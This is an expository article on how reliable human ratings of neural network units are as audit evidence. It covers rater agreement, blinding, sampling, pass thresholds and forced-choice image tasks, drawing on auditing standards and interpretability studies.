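# How reliable are human ratings of neural network units as audit evidence?

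## What is rated, and what an audit asks of the ratings

A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns, and nobody can tell what it has learned just by looking at the weights. One common way to find out is to take a single component of the network, collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, and ask a person what those inputs have in common. Researchers use such human ratings to compare networks and methods. A wrong rating does more damage in an audit, where someone checks a claim about a model so that other people can rely on it.

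### Units and their top activations

A unit is any component of a network whose activation an observer can read as a number for each input. The simplest unit is a neuron. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier in the network and passes it through a fixed function to produce its activation. Researchers say a neuron fires when its activation is large and is silent when its activation is near zero. In image networks, the usual unit is a channel, which is the output of one filter across the whole image.

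*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron in a small language model that appears to fire on base64 text. Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data in ordinary characters, so that "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=", and it often appears in web addresses. To find out what activates a neuron, a researcher runs the model on a large body of text, records the neuron's activation at every token, and reads the passages where it was highest, which are called the neuron's top activations. An interpretation is a description of what activates the neuron, and a label is a short interpretation, such as "base64 text".

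Because this model had only one layer, Elhage and colleagues could check the label against the model's weights instead of the passages. If *a* is the neuron's activation, *w* is the vector of its output weights, and *U* is the matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token, then the neuron adds *a* × *Uw* to the scores, leaving aside a normalisation step. *Uw* contains one number per token, and for this neuron the numbers were positive for odd mixed-case fragments and negative for common English words. The neuron therefore makes further base64 more likely once base64 has begun. In a one-layer model, a neuron has no other effect. In a deeper network, later layers rework its output before it reaches the scores, so the same calculation captures only part of the neuron's effect.

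### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Unlike the base64 neuron, many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Elhage and colleagues mention an image-network neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, and they consider their own results moderate evidence for it. A layer of *n* neurons can have only *n* directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. If most concepts occur rarely, a network can represent each one along its own nearly perpendicular direction, spread over many neurons, with a little interference when two concepts occur together. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts, so the inputs that activate it most strongly look unrelated.

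On that view the thing to rate is the direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list: *x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *x* is the vector of activations, *b* a fixed offset, each *d* a direction, and nearly all the strengths *f* are zero for any one input. A unit of this second network is a feature, and its strength *f* serves as its activation, so a rater can study its top activations exactly as with a neuron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, credit sparse autoencoders with extracting thousands of features that each have a single meaning, but warn that many of them may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does. (They also use "feature" more broadly, for any representation of a concept that people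 can understand. A rating study needs the narrower sense, because raters must have a number for each input.)

### What makes evidence good enough

Accounting standards set out what makes evidence good enough to support an auditor's conclusion. Most of their criteria also apply to audits of neural networks, though the standards don't bind the people who do them. The international standard is ISA 500. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the version issued by Ireland's audit regulator, requires evidence to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, which means relevant to the conclusion and reliable. *AS 1105*, from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public company audits, follows the same scheme.

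The wording of the international standard may soon change. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* includes a new definition of audit evidence, and its *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026) is open for comment until December 15, 2026.

An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of being wrong is higher, and less when the evidence is better. But the PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. In a rating study, using thirty raters instead of three will not fix a vague question or a misleading choice of inputs.

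Relevance is the logical connection between evidence and the claim it is meant to support. It can depend on the direction of the test. In IAASA's example, an auditor who suspects a firm of overstating its debts can start from the recorded debts and check them. If the suspicion is that the firm has left debts out, the recorded ones are no help, and the auditor has to start from later payments, unpaid invoices or suppliers' statements. Ratings also have a direction, normally from a unit to what activates it. Starting from a concept and looking for the units that respond to it is a separate test, which can give a different result.

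In accounting, the reliability of evidence depends on where it came from and how it was obtained. The PCAOB considers evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company more reliable than evidence from the company itself, and evidence that auditors obtain directly more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. An auditor who receives a file of ratings should therefore ask who the raters were, whether they had a stake in the result, and whether the developer chose the units and inputs they saw.

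### Reliability and validity

People who study measurement use "reliability" more narrowly, to mean consistency, and so does the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets the auditing standards for federal programmes. GAO's *Requirements* on evidence list validity as a separate test of whether evidence represents what it is supposed to represent. This distinction suits ratings. A rating is reliable to the degree that different raters, or one rater on two occasions, judge the same unit the same way. It is valid to the degree that the judgement is true of the unit, whether or not raters agree.

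Raters can agree perfectly on a wrong label. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that appears to fire on numbers only when they count people. Suppose five raters each read its top twenty passages, which happen to be about crowds, casualties and town populations, and all five write "numbers". The label is wrong because the neuron does not fire on prices, dates or distances, but the passages contain none of these, so no rater could notice the error. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own rating experiment, where evaluators saw the pattern occur without the neuron firing only if the same snippet also contained a case where it did fire.

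The judgement that a unit has one clear meaning can fail in a similar way. If the neuron for cat heads, car fronts and paws responded much more strongly to cat heads than to the rest, its top activations would all be cats, and every rater would rate it as clear. Elhage and colleagues added a caveat after publication that top activations show only whether a neuron has a single meaning when it fires strongly. They wrote that later experiments had made them less hopeful that this reveals much about the neuron in general.

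In both cases the raters agree because they all looked at the same unrepresentative inputs. Adding raters would make the agreement look more convincing but would not make the judgement more accurate.

Disagreement between raters limits the validity of their ratings. Suppose two raters mark each unit "clear" or "not clear", every unit has a correct answer, and the raters agree on a fraction *p* of the units. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Even if they are right every time they agree, their average accuracy is at most *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, or (1 + *p*)/2. Agreement on 80% of units thus caps average accuracy at 90%. An auditor can therefore reject a study for low agreement. High agreement alone is not enough to accept one, because it guarantees no useful minimum accuracy, and two raters who always agree may always be wrong.

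### Three claims that ratings might support

How much any of this matters depends on what the audit wants to conclude. A developer might offer ratings in support of at least three kinds of claim:

1. This unit represents X.
2. A given share of the units is interpretable.
3. No unit represents Y.

Developers need to claim that a unit represents a concept if, for example, they propose to monitor a model by watching one feature. Barez and colleagues say that a neuron representing the concept of blue should have a large activation whenever the word "blue" appears and an activation close to zero otherwise. Changing the activation by hand should also push the model's output towards or away from blue things.

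Top activations provide evidence for only part of that claim. They help estimate the probability that X is present when the unit fires strongly. The claim also depends on the probability that the unit fires when X is present, and the two can differ widely. For the people-counting neuron and the label "numbers", the first probability is close to one, but the second may be quite low. A monitor that relied on that label would miss most numbers. Estimating the second probability requires collecting cases of X independently of the unit and measuring the unit's activation on them.

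Raters cannot test the causal condition, because reading passages does not show what would happen if the activation changed. Meeting every condition is slow. Elhage and colleagues cite a group that used two papers and seven lines of evidence to establish that a handful of neurons in an image network detect curves. An audit can do this for a few very important units, but hardly for thousands.

**A given share of the units is interpretable.** This claim can still be accurate if raters misjudge some units, because wrongly passed and wrongly failed units partly cancel out, but mistakes that all the raters share do not. To support the claim, an auditor first needs a test that a unit can pass or fail and a stated population, such as all the neurons in one layer, and then a random sample from that population and a margin of error.

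Ratings of hand-picked units can't support conclusions about the rest of a network. The PCAOB lets auditors examine items chosen for a special characteristic, but does not let them project the results to other items. A single paper can include both hand-picked and randomly drawn units. Elhage and colleagues drew neurons at random for their rating experiment, but selected several, including the people-counting neuron, to illustrate their findings. The selected neurons can't show how common such neurons are.

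Even a reliable finding that 60% of units pass does not show that anyone understands 60% of what the model does, because the units that fail may account for more of its behavior.

**No unit represents Y.** This is often the finding that safety auditors most want, with Y standing for something like an intention to deceive the user. Barez and colleagues count verifying that a model lacks a capability among the tasks that most require examining its internals, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. The claim is also by far the hardest of the three to support with ratings, because it covers units that nobody rated. Suppose a layer has 100,000 features and exactly one represents Y. A random sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including it. Finding no feature for Y in such a sample would be good evidence that such features are not common, but almost no evidence that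 there are none.

Rating every unit would remove the sampling problem, but an audit could still miss Y. If the dataset contains no examples of Y, none can appear among the top activations of a unit for Y. Raters may also fail to recognise Y when they see it. Y may also lack its own unit, because it is one of several meanings of a polysemantic neuron or lies in the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct (the reason for the ≈ sign in the formula above).

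Elhage and colleagues encountered a version of this last problem. After they changed a model's activation function, raters found more of its neurons interpretable. But they also found evidence that the change may hide some other concepts by shrinking them to small activations, which a later step in the network scales back up. The share of units rated interpretable can therefore rise while the evidence that the model contains no other concepts gets weaker.

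Going through units one at a time is like going through a company's recorded debts when the claim is that no debts are missing from the record. A more relevant test would start with many varied inputs in which Y is present and look for any unit, or combination of units, whose activation distinguishes them from similar inputs without Y. Such a search could still miss something.

Ratings are much better at refuting the claim than at supporting it, because a single unit that really does represent Y is enough to refute it. Similarly, IAASA says that inquiry, the auditor's term for asking knowledgeable people questions, may reveal a misstatement but ordinarily is not enough on its own to show that there is none.

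## Asking raters whether a unit looks interpretable

The most common way to rate a unit is to show someone its top activations and ask for a quick verdict on whether they have anything in common. The rater does not have to predict anything or test the idea on new inputs, so it is practical to collect verdicts for hundreds of units. A paper or developer then reports the fraction that pass as the share of units that are interpretable. That share depends on the network, but also on how strict the raters are, how long they look, and what counts as a pass.

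### The Softmax Linear Units experiment

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic ran a rating experiment to test whether a change to a language model would make its neurons easier to interpret. They replaced the usual activation function with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU. In a SoLU layer, large values suppress small ones, so inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 come out as roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. The team compared models with and without SoLU in five sizes, from 1 layer to 64, and took 60 random neurons from each of the ten models. The SoLU models also had an extra normalisation step. To separate its effect, the team added 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the step but not SoLU, which brought the total to 660.

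For each neuron, a rater typically saw 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, with the neuron's firings highlighted in shades of red. The rater spent one to two minutes looking for a common theme, then marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings, and not interpretable otherwise. The neurons came in random order, and raters did not know which model each was from. At this pace, rating all 660 neurons once takes 11 to 22 hours.

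Elhage and colleagues claimed only that passing neurons suggested a plausible interpretation after a small amount of human attention, not that they were actually interpretable. They expected that some interpretations would prove wrong on closer inspection, and that some neurons would have a simple meaning that raters missed in the time they had.

In the models with up to 40 layers, raters judged about 35% of ordinary neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. The share for the model with only the extra normalisation step was about halfway between. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 33% for ordinary neurons and 42% for SoLU neurons. With 60 neurons from each model, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance.

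### One rater who passed half as many

Three of the authors rated the neurons. Two of them rated about 40% of the ordinary neurons interpretable and the third about 20%, but all three rated about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. The increase with SoLU was therefore about 40 percentage points in the third author's ratings, twice the increase in the other two authors' ratings.

When the team discussed the difference after unblinding the data, their impression was that the third rater had been stricter, and in particular less willing to ignore small activations. That would explain why only the ordinary neurons were rated lower, because SoLU suppresses small activations and so probably gave this rater less to object to. A rater who was stricter about everything should have passed fewer SoLU neurons too. But the raters arrived at the explanation about small activations after seeing the results,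 and Elhage and colleagues hesitated to draw a strong conclusion from it.

Their description of the experiment leaves open whether the three raters judged the same neurons. If they divided the neurons equally, each judged about 100 ordinary ones, and a gap of 20 points is too large to come from chance differences between their sets of neurons. If they all judged the same neurons, the strict rater disagreed with each of the others on at least 20% of the ordinary ones. The matching 60% for SoLU neurons isn't evidence of agreement, because two raters who each pass 60% of the same neurons could agree on as few as 20% of them.

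Differences in strictness are easier to resolve than other disagreements, because raters who differ only in strictness rank the units in the same order and just need to agree on a cutoff. A common cutoff would not help raters whose verdicts are unrelated, since they share no ranking. An auditor can distinguish the two cases if raters judge the same units. Suppose one rater passes 20 units out of 100 and another passes 40. If the first rater is only stricter, all 20 will be among the 40, and the two will agree on 80 units. If their verdicts are unrelated, only about 8 of the 20 will be among the 40, and they will agree on about 56 units.

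There is some evidence that experts differ mainly in strictness. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three experts sort a language model's features into categories, including one for features that machine-written explanations described well and one for features with no coherent pattern. The experts reached moderate to substantial agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa between 0.48 and 0.66) and differed mainly in how strict they were when choosing between those two categories. But only 33 of the 233 features in the comparison had final labels from more than one expert.

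Close but unequal scores are weaker evidence that some raters are stricter than others. For *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine evaluators scored an interpretability system on seven qualities, such as faithfulness and usefulness. On average, their scores matched exactly 32% of the time and came within one point 78% of the time, yet their agreement beyond chance was close to zero. The paper attributes this pattern to evaluators with different expertise using the scale differently. That may be right, but the 78% figure doesn't show it, because scores clustered around the same point will be close whatever the evaluators think of a particular item. A better check would be to subtract each evaluator's average score from their ratings and see whether agreement improves.

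Agreement also depends on what the raters have to decide. In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), two researchers independently rated written interpretations of the same 40 features. They agreed on 92.5% of pass-or-fail verdicts, but on only 70% of classifications of how the meaning of a feature's inputs related to its effect on the model's output. Neither task required finding a theme in a page of snippets with no interpretation to start from, so an auditor should not assume 92.5% agreement in a study that does.

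### Yes, maybe and no

In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind used raters' quick judgments to compare sparse autoencoders. Their paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a Gated design that calculates separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. This design reconstructed a model's activations better than the standard one, and they wanted to check that its features were not harder to interpret.

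The raters were authors or colleagues with experience of interpreting features. Five of them judged features from the language model Pythia-2.8B. At each of 15 places in the model, each rater judged one feature from a Gated autoencoder and one from a standard autoencoder, for a total of 150 features (5 × 15 × 2). Seven raters did the same at 12 places in a second model, Gemma-7B, but one of them judged twice as many features as the others, so the total was 192 (8 × 12 × 2).

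In both cases the number of features equals the number of verdicts, so no feature had two raters, and we can't calculate from this study how often two people would agree about the same feature. The authors found weak evidence that some raters gave higher answers overall than others (p = 0.01 across both models, though raters saw different mixes of the two). They concluded that the labels still had a significant subjective component.

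Raters saw text from the whole range of a feature's activations, although the question concerned the highest ones in particular. They wrote an explanation if they found one, then answered yes, maybe or no to whether the feature was interpretable. The team scored these answers 2, 1 and 0, paired each Gated feature with a standard feature that the same rater had judged at the same place in the same model, and averaged the differences in score.

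Gated features were rated 0.13 higher on average. Over 171 pairs, that is about 22 more steps up than down, where one step is, for example, from "no" to "maybe". The 90% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26. (A figure caption gives it as a 95% interval, but the appendix also uses 90% intervals, and 90% fits better with the one-sided test result, p = 0.06.) The team concluded that the two designs were similarly interpretable. The data better support the more modest claim that the Gated features were not noticeably worse, which was what the team needed to know.

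Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) followed up in *Jumping Ahead* by comparing the Gated and TopK designs with a new one called JumpReLU. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 autoencoders, for 405 verdicts. They again saw examples from the full range of activations, but were now asked whether the feature was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it mostly had a single meaning. The three designs received similar mixes of yes, maybe and no. The team reported no measure of agreement with these results. Pooling the verdicts gives 135 per design, which is enough to compare designs, but five verdicts per autoencoder are far too few to certify any one of them, since each has about 131,000 features.

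### How the rules move the share

With a pass mark of 80%, a neuron can pass even if about four of its 20 snippets are unrelated. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, required a clear pattern in all 20 top examples. They passed between 60% and 97% of the features they sampled from each layer of GPT-2 Small, an older language model, averaging 80%. Their features may well have been cleaner than Anthropic's neurons, and the two studies also used different models and raters, so comparing their pass rates can't show how much the pass mark matters. Kissane and colleagues' two raters examined the features together, so there are no separate verdicts to compare.

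A percentage alone does not fully define a pass mark, because the result also depends on how broad a category raters may accept. Anthropic's instructions listed both the word "apple" and any phrase relating to music as examples of acceptable rules. Broader categories make 80% easier to reach, and "formal writing" would cover a large part of many datasets. A study can limit this problem by having raters write down the rule and count the snippets that fit it. An auditor can then reject the vaguest rules or apply a different pass mark without repeating the work.

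The share of units rated interpretable also depends on which units are counted. Kissane and colleagues left out dead features, which almost never fire and so have few or no top activations to rate. That is reasonable for studying what an autoencoder has learned, but the resulting share applies only to live features. In several of the standard autoencoders that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues trained on a late layer of Gemma-7B, fewer than 4% of the features were alive. A developer could truthfully report that 80% of the live features in such an autoencoder are interpretable, even though nearly all of its features are dead.

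Giving raters more time can raise or lower the share of units they rate as interpretable, since they may discover a pattern or exceptions to one. Elhage and colleagues suggested that the 64-layer model's neurons might represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater would be less likely to identify in a minute or two. One expert in the study by Kim and colleagues, who spent about a minute or less on each label, read a machine-written suggestion that a feature was about "missing" things, found few matching examples, and marked its explanations as needing revision. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the verdict. Kim and colleagues attributed the initial mistake to reading the suggestion before the examples. The two experts who looked at the examples first did not make this kind of error.

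If raters can answer "maybe", the analyst has to decide how to count it. If 60 units out of 100 get a yes, 20 a maybe and 20 a no, the interpretable share is 60% if a maybe fails, 80% if it passes, and 70% if it counts as half. Finer scales have the same problem. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated units from 0 to 100, and randomly chosen features averaged 52.8. A mean near 53 could come from features that are all half clear, or from a roughly even mixture of very clear and very unclear ones. To turn the scores into a share, the analyst has to pick a cut-off, and an analyst who has already seen the scores can pick one that makes the result look better.

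### What blinding protects

Most of these researchers wanted to compare models or methods rather than certify one, and the level of the ratings matters less for a comparison. Let *s* be the true share of interpretable units in a model, *h* the probability that raters pass an interpretable unit, and *e* the probability that they pass one that is not interpretable. The share they report is then *hs* + *e*(1 − *s*). If a second model has a true share of *t*, the difference between the two reported shares is (*h* − *e*)(*t* − *s*). Suppose the true shares are 30% and 50%, and raters pass 90% of interpretable units and 20% of the others. They will report 41% and 55%. Both reported shares are wrong, and the gap between them is 14 points instead of 20, but the model with the larger true share still ranks higher.

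This defence works only if *h* and *e* are the same for both models, and a rater's stake in the result can make them differ. Nelson Elhage, for example, implemented and trained the SoLU models and was also one of the three raters. Such a rater might judge borderline neurons more generously if they came from the new model. Blinding prevents this as long as the raters can't tell where a unit came from. A debugging problem led the Gated study's raters to judge one group of Gemma-7B features separately, so they knew which part of the model those features came from, though this did not reveal which design had produced them. In the SoLU experiment, the raters might have been able to guess a neuron's source from its highlights. SoLU suppresses small activations, so its neurons may have had visibly fewer faint highlights, and the raters knew what SoLU does. A simple check is to ask raters to guess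 the source of each unit and see whether they beat chance.

Comparing verdicts by the same rater, as the Gated study did, also removes constant differences in strictness between raters. Its raters differed in how high they scored features overall, but the study found no sign across the two models that they differed in how much they preferred Gated features (p = 0.71). *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar pilot result. Four people and two AI models scored sets of generated images meant to show what activates each of 100 features, without knowing which method had produced each set. The same method ranked first in all the human and AI scores.

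In the SoLU experiment, the disagreement between raters changed the size of the result, though not its direction, because the third rater was stricter about something that SoLU itself changes. Elhage and colleagues later added a more serious caveat about top activations. They were pessimistic about the metric at least where developers start optimising for clean top activations, and they wrote that it is probably not a good guide for experiments on model design, which is what they had used it for. In the terms used above, a design change that favours clean top activations raises *e*. More neurons pass without having a single meaning, and blinding doesn't prevent this, because the raters may be describing the snippets correctly.

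An audit of a single model cannot use this defence, because there is no second model to compare and the claim is about the size of the share itself. The developer's own raters have a stake in a high share, and there is no model label to hide from them. An auditor can restore some blinding by mixing in decoys that ought to fail, such as pages of snippets taken from many different units. If raters pass 15% of the decoys and 60% of the real units, then at least (0.60 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or about 53%, of the real pages have a common theme, assuming that raters are as lenient with real pages that lack a theme as they are with decoys. This corrects for lenient raters, but not for top activations that misrepresent the unit.

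## Asking raters to predict what activates a unit

Raters can look at new inputs and predict which one activates a unit more. Their predictions can be checked against the unit's measured activations, whereas a judgment that a unit looks interpretable can't be marked right or wrong. This means raters can't raise the score by being lenient, even if they have a stake in the result. The score still depends heavily on which new inputs they see, and people can score well without being able to say what the unit represents.

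### One trial

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual form of the task for image networks. A rater sees nine reference images that activate a unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly, along with two new query images, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The rater picks the query image they think activates the unit more. The unit's score is the proportion of correct answers, with 50% expected from guessing.

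In the first experiment, ten people predicted what activates channels of GoogLeNet, an older image network. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with synthetic images optimised to activate the channel as strongly as possible. With no references, they were close to chance. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between lay people and people who knew this kind of network, so a study may not need experts. The number of references mattered more. People were right 73% of the time when they saw one strongly activating photograph, and 91% of the time when they saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones.

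Raters' scores did not always match people's impressions. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and the researchers were often surprised that someone had picked the right query and could not identify why. Some of the channels in those cases might well have failed the kind of quick judgment described in the previous section.

Borowski and colleagues designed the task to find the best performance people could achieve. They took the query images from the extremes of each channel's activation and warned that images with less extreme activations might give different results.

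### Nine networks and 767 units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task to test whether units are easier to interpret in larger networks or in networks trained on more data. Their nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and the training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. For the main comparison, they randomly selected 84 units from each network. Their published data cover 767 units.

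They picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, because many of these networks have more units in their later layers. This spreads the sample across the network, but makes a unit in a small layer more likely to be picked than one in a large layer. An auditor who wants the average over all units would have to reweight the scores.

The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each completed at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five catch trials that had obvious answers. Thirty people judged each unit. Raters did not need to know what a unit was, because the team asked them only which set of references a query fitted better. After each trial, the team told them whether they had been right.

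The team collected 133,310 responses from more than 1,900 people, but only 76,000 passed the quality checks. They rejected workers who missed more than one catch trial, finished too quickly or too slowly, or chose the same position on the screen more than 90% of the time. About 10,600 responses failed only because the worker had taken part more than once. That still leaves 35% of all responses rejected for other reasons. Scores therefore describe people who pay attention and can do the task, which is reasonable if the goal is to measure the units. But an auditor should check that a developer fixed the rejection rules before seeing the scores. Zimmermann and colleagues published the rejected responses along with the accepted ones, which lets others test how much the rules matter. (Version 1.0 of the dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), has slightly lower counts than the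 final paper.)

With photographs as references, raters were correct about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and no newer network did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Synthetic references were less helpful than photographs in all seven networks where the team tried them.

Like the mean ratings in the previous section, an average score can hide differences between units. Raters would average 80% if they were right 80% of the time on every unit, but also if they were always right on 60% of the units and guessed on the rest. Zimmermann and colleagues found considerable differences between units of the same network, so an audit needs the distribution of scores as well as the mean. Each unit's score is also imprecise. With 30 answers per unit and a true rate of 80%, the standard error is about 7 percentage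 points, so any pass mark for a single unit has to allow for that error.

The study cost about $12,000 in worker payments and fees. The team estimated that scoring all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. The actual cost may be higher, because the study cost about 16 cents per accepted response, and at that rate the total would be over $30,000. Scoring a sparse autoencoder with 100,000 features at the same rate would cost nearly half a million dollars. An auditor would have to rate a sample or use an automated version of the task, such as the one proposed in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024).

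### Less extreme query images

The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the task. The images came from ImageNet's training set, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. For each unit, the team took the strong references from the 180 images that activated it most, and the strong queries from the next 20. Raters were thus extending a pattern from the most extreme images to others almost as extreme.

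Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on far more data. They kept the references the same but took the strong queries from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activation, and made the weak queries less extreme to match. Scores fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling as the queries became less extreme. With synthetic references, raters were already close to chance at the 99th percentile. (By mistake, the team did not use exactly the same units at every level of difficulty, but the 63 units that all levels shared showed the same decline.)

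The move to the 99th percentile is a large change in rank, though the paper describes it as a slight increase in difficulty. About 12,800 training images activate a unit more strongly than an image at the 99th percentile does, compared with fewer than 200 for a strong query in the easy version.

Almost every unit scored lower on the harder task, and a high score on the easy task did not reliably predict which units would still score well. An auditor therefore can't assume that the best units on an easy task would also pass a harder one. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found a similar decline when they simulated the task with a measure of image similarity instead of human raters, so the decline doesn't seem to come only from raters getting tired or confused.

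The fall has at least two possible explanations, with different implications. One is that the units respond to other things at moderate activations, so what raters learn from the references is true only at the extremes. That would cast doubt on any label based on top activations.

The other possibility is that the pattern is rare. Suppose a unit detects a single ImageNet category perfectly and responds to nothing else. About 1,280 training images belong to that category, so an image at the 99th percentile, ranked around 12,800th, would not contain it, and even raters who understood the unit perfectly would have to guess. A rare but clear pattern could therefore produce a very high score on the easy task and a score near 50% at the 99th percentile, which might partly explain why the easy scores predicted so little. An auditor can check for this by looking at the unit's activations. If the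 unit barely activates at the 99th percentile, a low score there is not evidence against the label.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task was unfair. If a unit's strongest activations formed a separate peak, with a different cause from the rest, the references would not help raters judge the queries. They plotted the activations of 15 random GoogLeNet units and found one smooth peak for each. This is weak evidence that the task was fair, because GoogLeNet was not one of the two networks in the harder trials and a smooth distribution can still mix several kinds of image. An audit should still count a unit with a separate peak as a failure if the developer's label is meant to cover moderate activations too.

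### Right answers by elimination

Raters can also get the right answer by working out what the unit does not respond to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, give an example in which it is easier to infer that the pattern has nothing to do with monkeys than to identify the pattern itself. They tried to prevent this by choosing weak references from the same categories as the strong ones, such as fish for a unit that responds to fish scales. After reviewing the trials, they thought this had only partly worked.

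*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) later measured the size of the problem by replacing the strong references with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Raters should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on units from ResNet-50 and 53.6% on units from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a newer type of image network). Since Borowski and colleagues' participants scored close to chance without any references, the points above 50% probably come from the weak references.

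In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its own, so the 2026 paper concludes that the ranking reverses. The previous section's correction for decoys gives a different result. With the baseline *b* in place of the decoys' pass rate, the fraction of trials in which raters recognised the pattern is (score − *b*)/(1 − *b*), or about 57% for both networks. The data support the claim that raw scores are not comparable between networks, but whether ViT-B/32 is more interpretable than ResNet-50 depends on which correction one uses.

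For an audit of a single network, raters' absolute accuracy matters more than the ranking. On this calculation, raters who scored 83% recognised the pattern in only about 57% of trials, even on the easy task. A developer who submits forced-choice scores should therefore run the same control on the same units and report both numbers.

### Directions and sparse autoencoder features

The 2023 study tested individual units, many of which may be polysemantic. Colin and colleagues (2024) asked whether people do better with directions that combine several units. For each of 80 neurons in ResNet-50, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as sums of a few non-negative parts, to find ten directions in the layer. They kept the direction that was strongest in the most images. With the control for categories, raters scored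 85.1% on the directions and 76.2% on the neurons. In a second network, VGG16, they scored 81.5% on the directions and 77.1% on the neurons.

This is good evidence that a neuron's top images often contain a clearer pattern than the neuron as a whole. It is weaker evidence about complete sets of directions, because the researchers built each set around one neuron and tested only the most common direction in each set. They leave testing directions learned from a whole layer's activations to future work.

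The study also shows how much scores can vary between experiments. In the experiment without the control for categories, the half that tested neurons repeated Zimmermann and colleagues' protocol on ResNet-50 with a similar but not identical set of units. The average score was 78.8%, compared with 83.0% in the original. The 95% intervals do not overlap, although Colin and colleagues reasonably call this a replication. The gap of about four points is nearly as large as the 4.7-point advantage of directions over neurons in the same experiment. An auditor should compare a new score only with scores measured in the same study.

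Human tests of sparse autoencoder features are less common. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) write in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that researchers very often evaluate such features in image networks without a user study. The forced-choice task also suits these features poorly. A feature has zero activation on most images, so these images all tie for the lowest activation, and the choice of weak references among them is arbitrary. If a feature is active on fewer than 1% of images, its activation at the 99th percentile is also zero, and the harder versions of the task no longer test anything.

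In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with a single new image and asked raters to click where they thought the feature appeared, so raters had no second image to rule out. Raters first studied nine strongly activating photographs, maps of where the feature was active in each, and a synthetic image. The team scored each click against a similar map of the new image, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the best possible. Median scores ranged from 71 to 86 across six vision transformers. The four foundation models, trained for general use, all scored below the conventionally trained network of the same size.

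One weakness of the clicking task is that its correct answer is a map estimated by a separate method, whereas in the forced-choice task the network's own activations determine which query is right. Rescoring the clicks with another method did leave the broad order of the networks unchanged. The task also presupposes that the feature appears somewhere in the new image, so it tests whether raters can locate a feature but not whether they can predict which images activate it. Finally, the team spread their trials over 500 to 1,300 features per network, which is efficient for comparing networks, but each feature received only about one to three clicks, too few to certify a particular feature.

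### What a score can certify

A high score shows that people can extend a visual pattern to new images, but not that they can name the pattern or would give it the same name. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that photographs that activate a feather unit would mostly show birds, along with beaks, claws, greenery and blue sky. One rater could think the unit responds to feathers, another to birds, and a third to things photographed against the sky, and all three could still pick the same query image every time.

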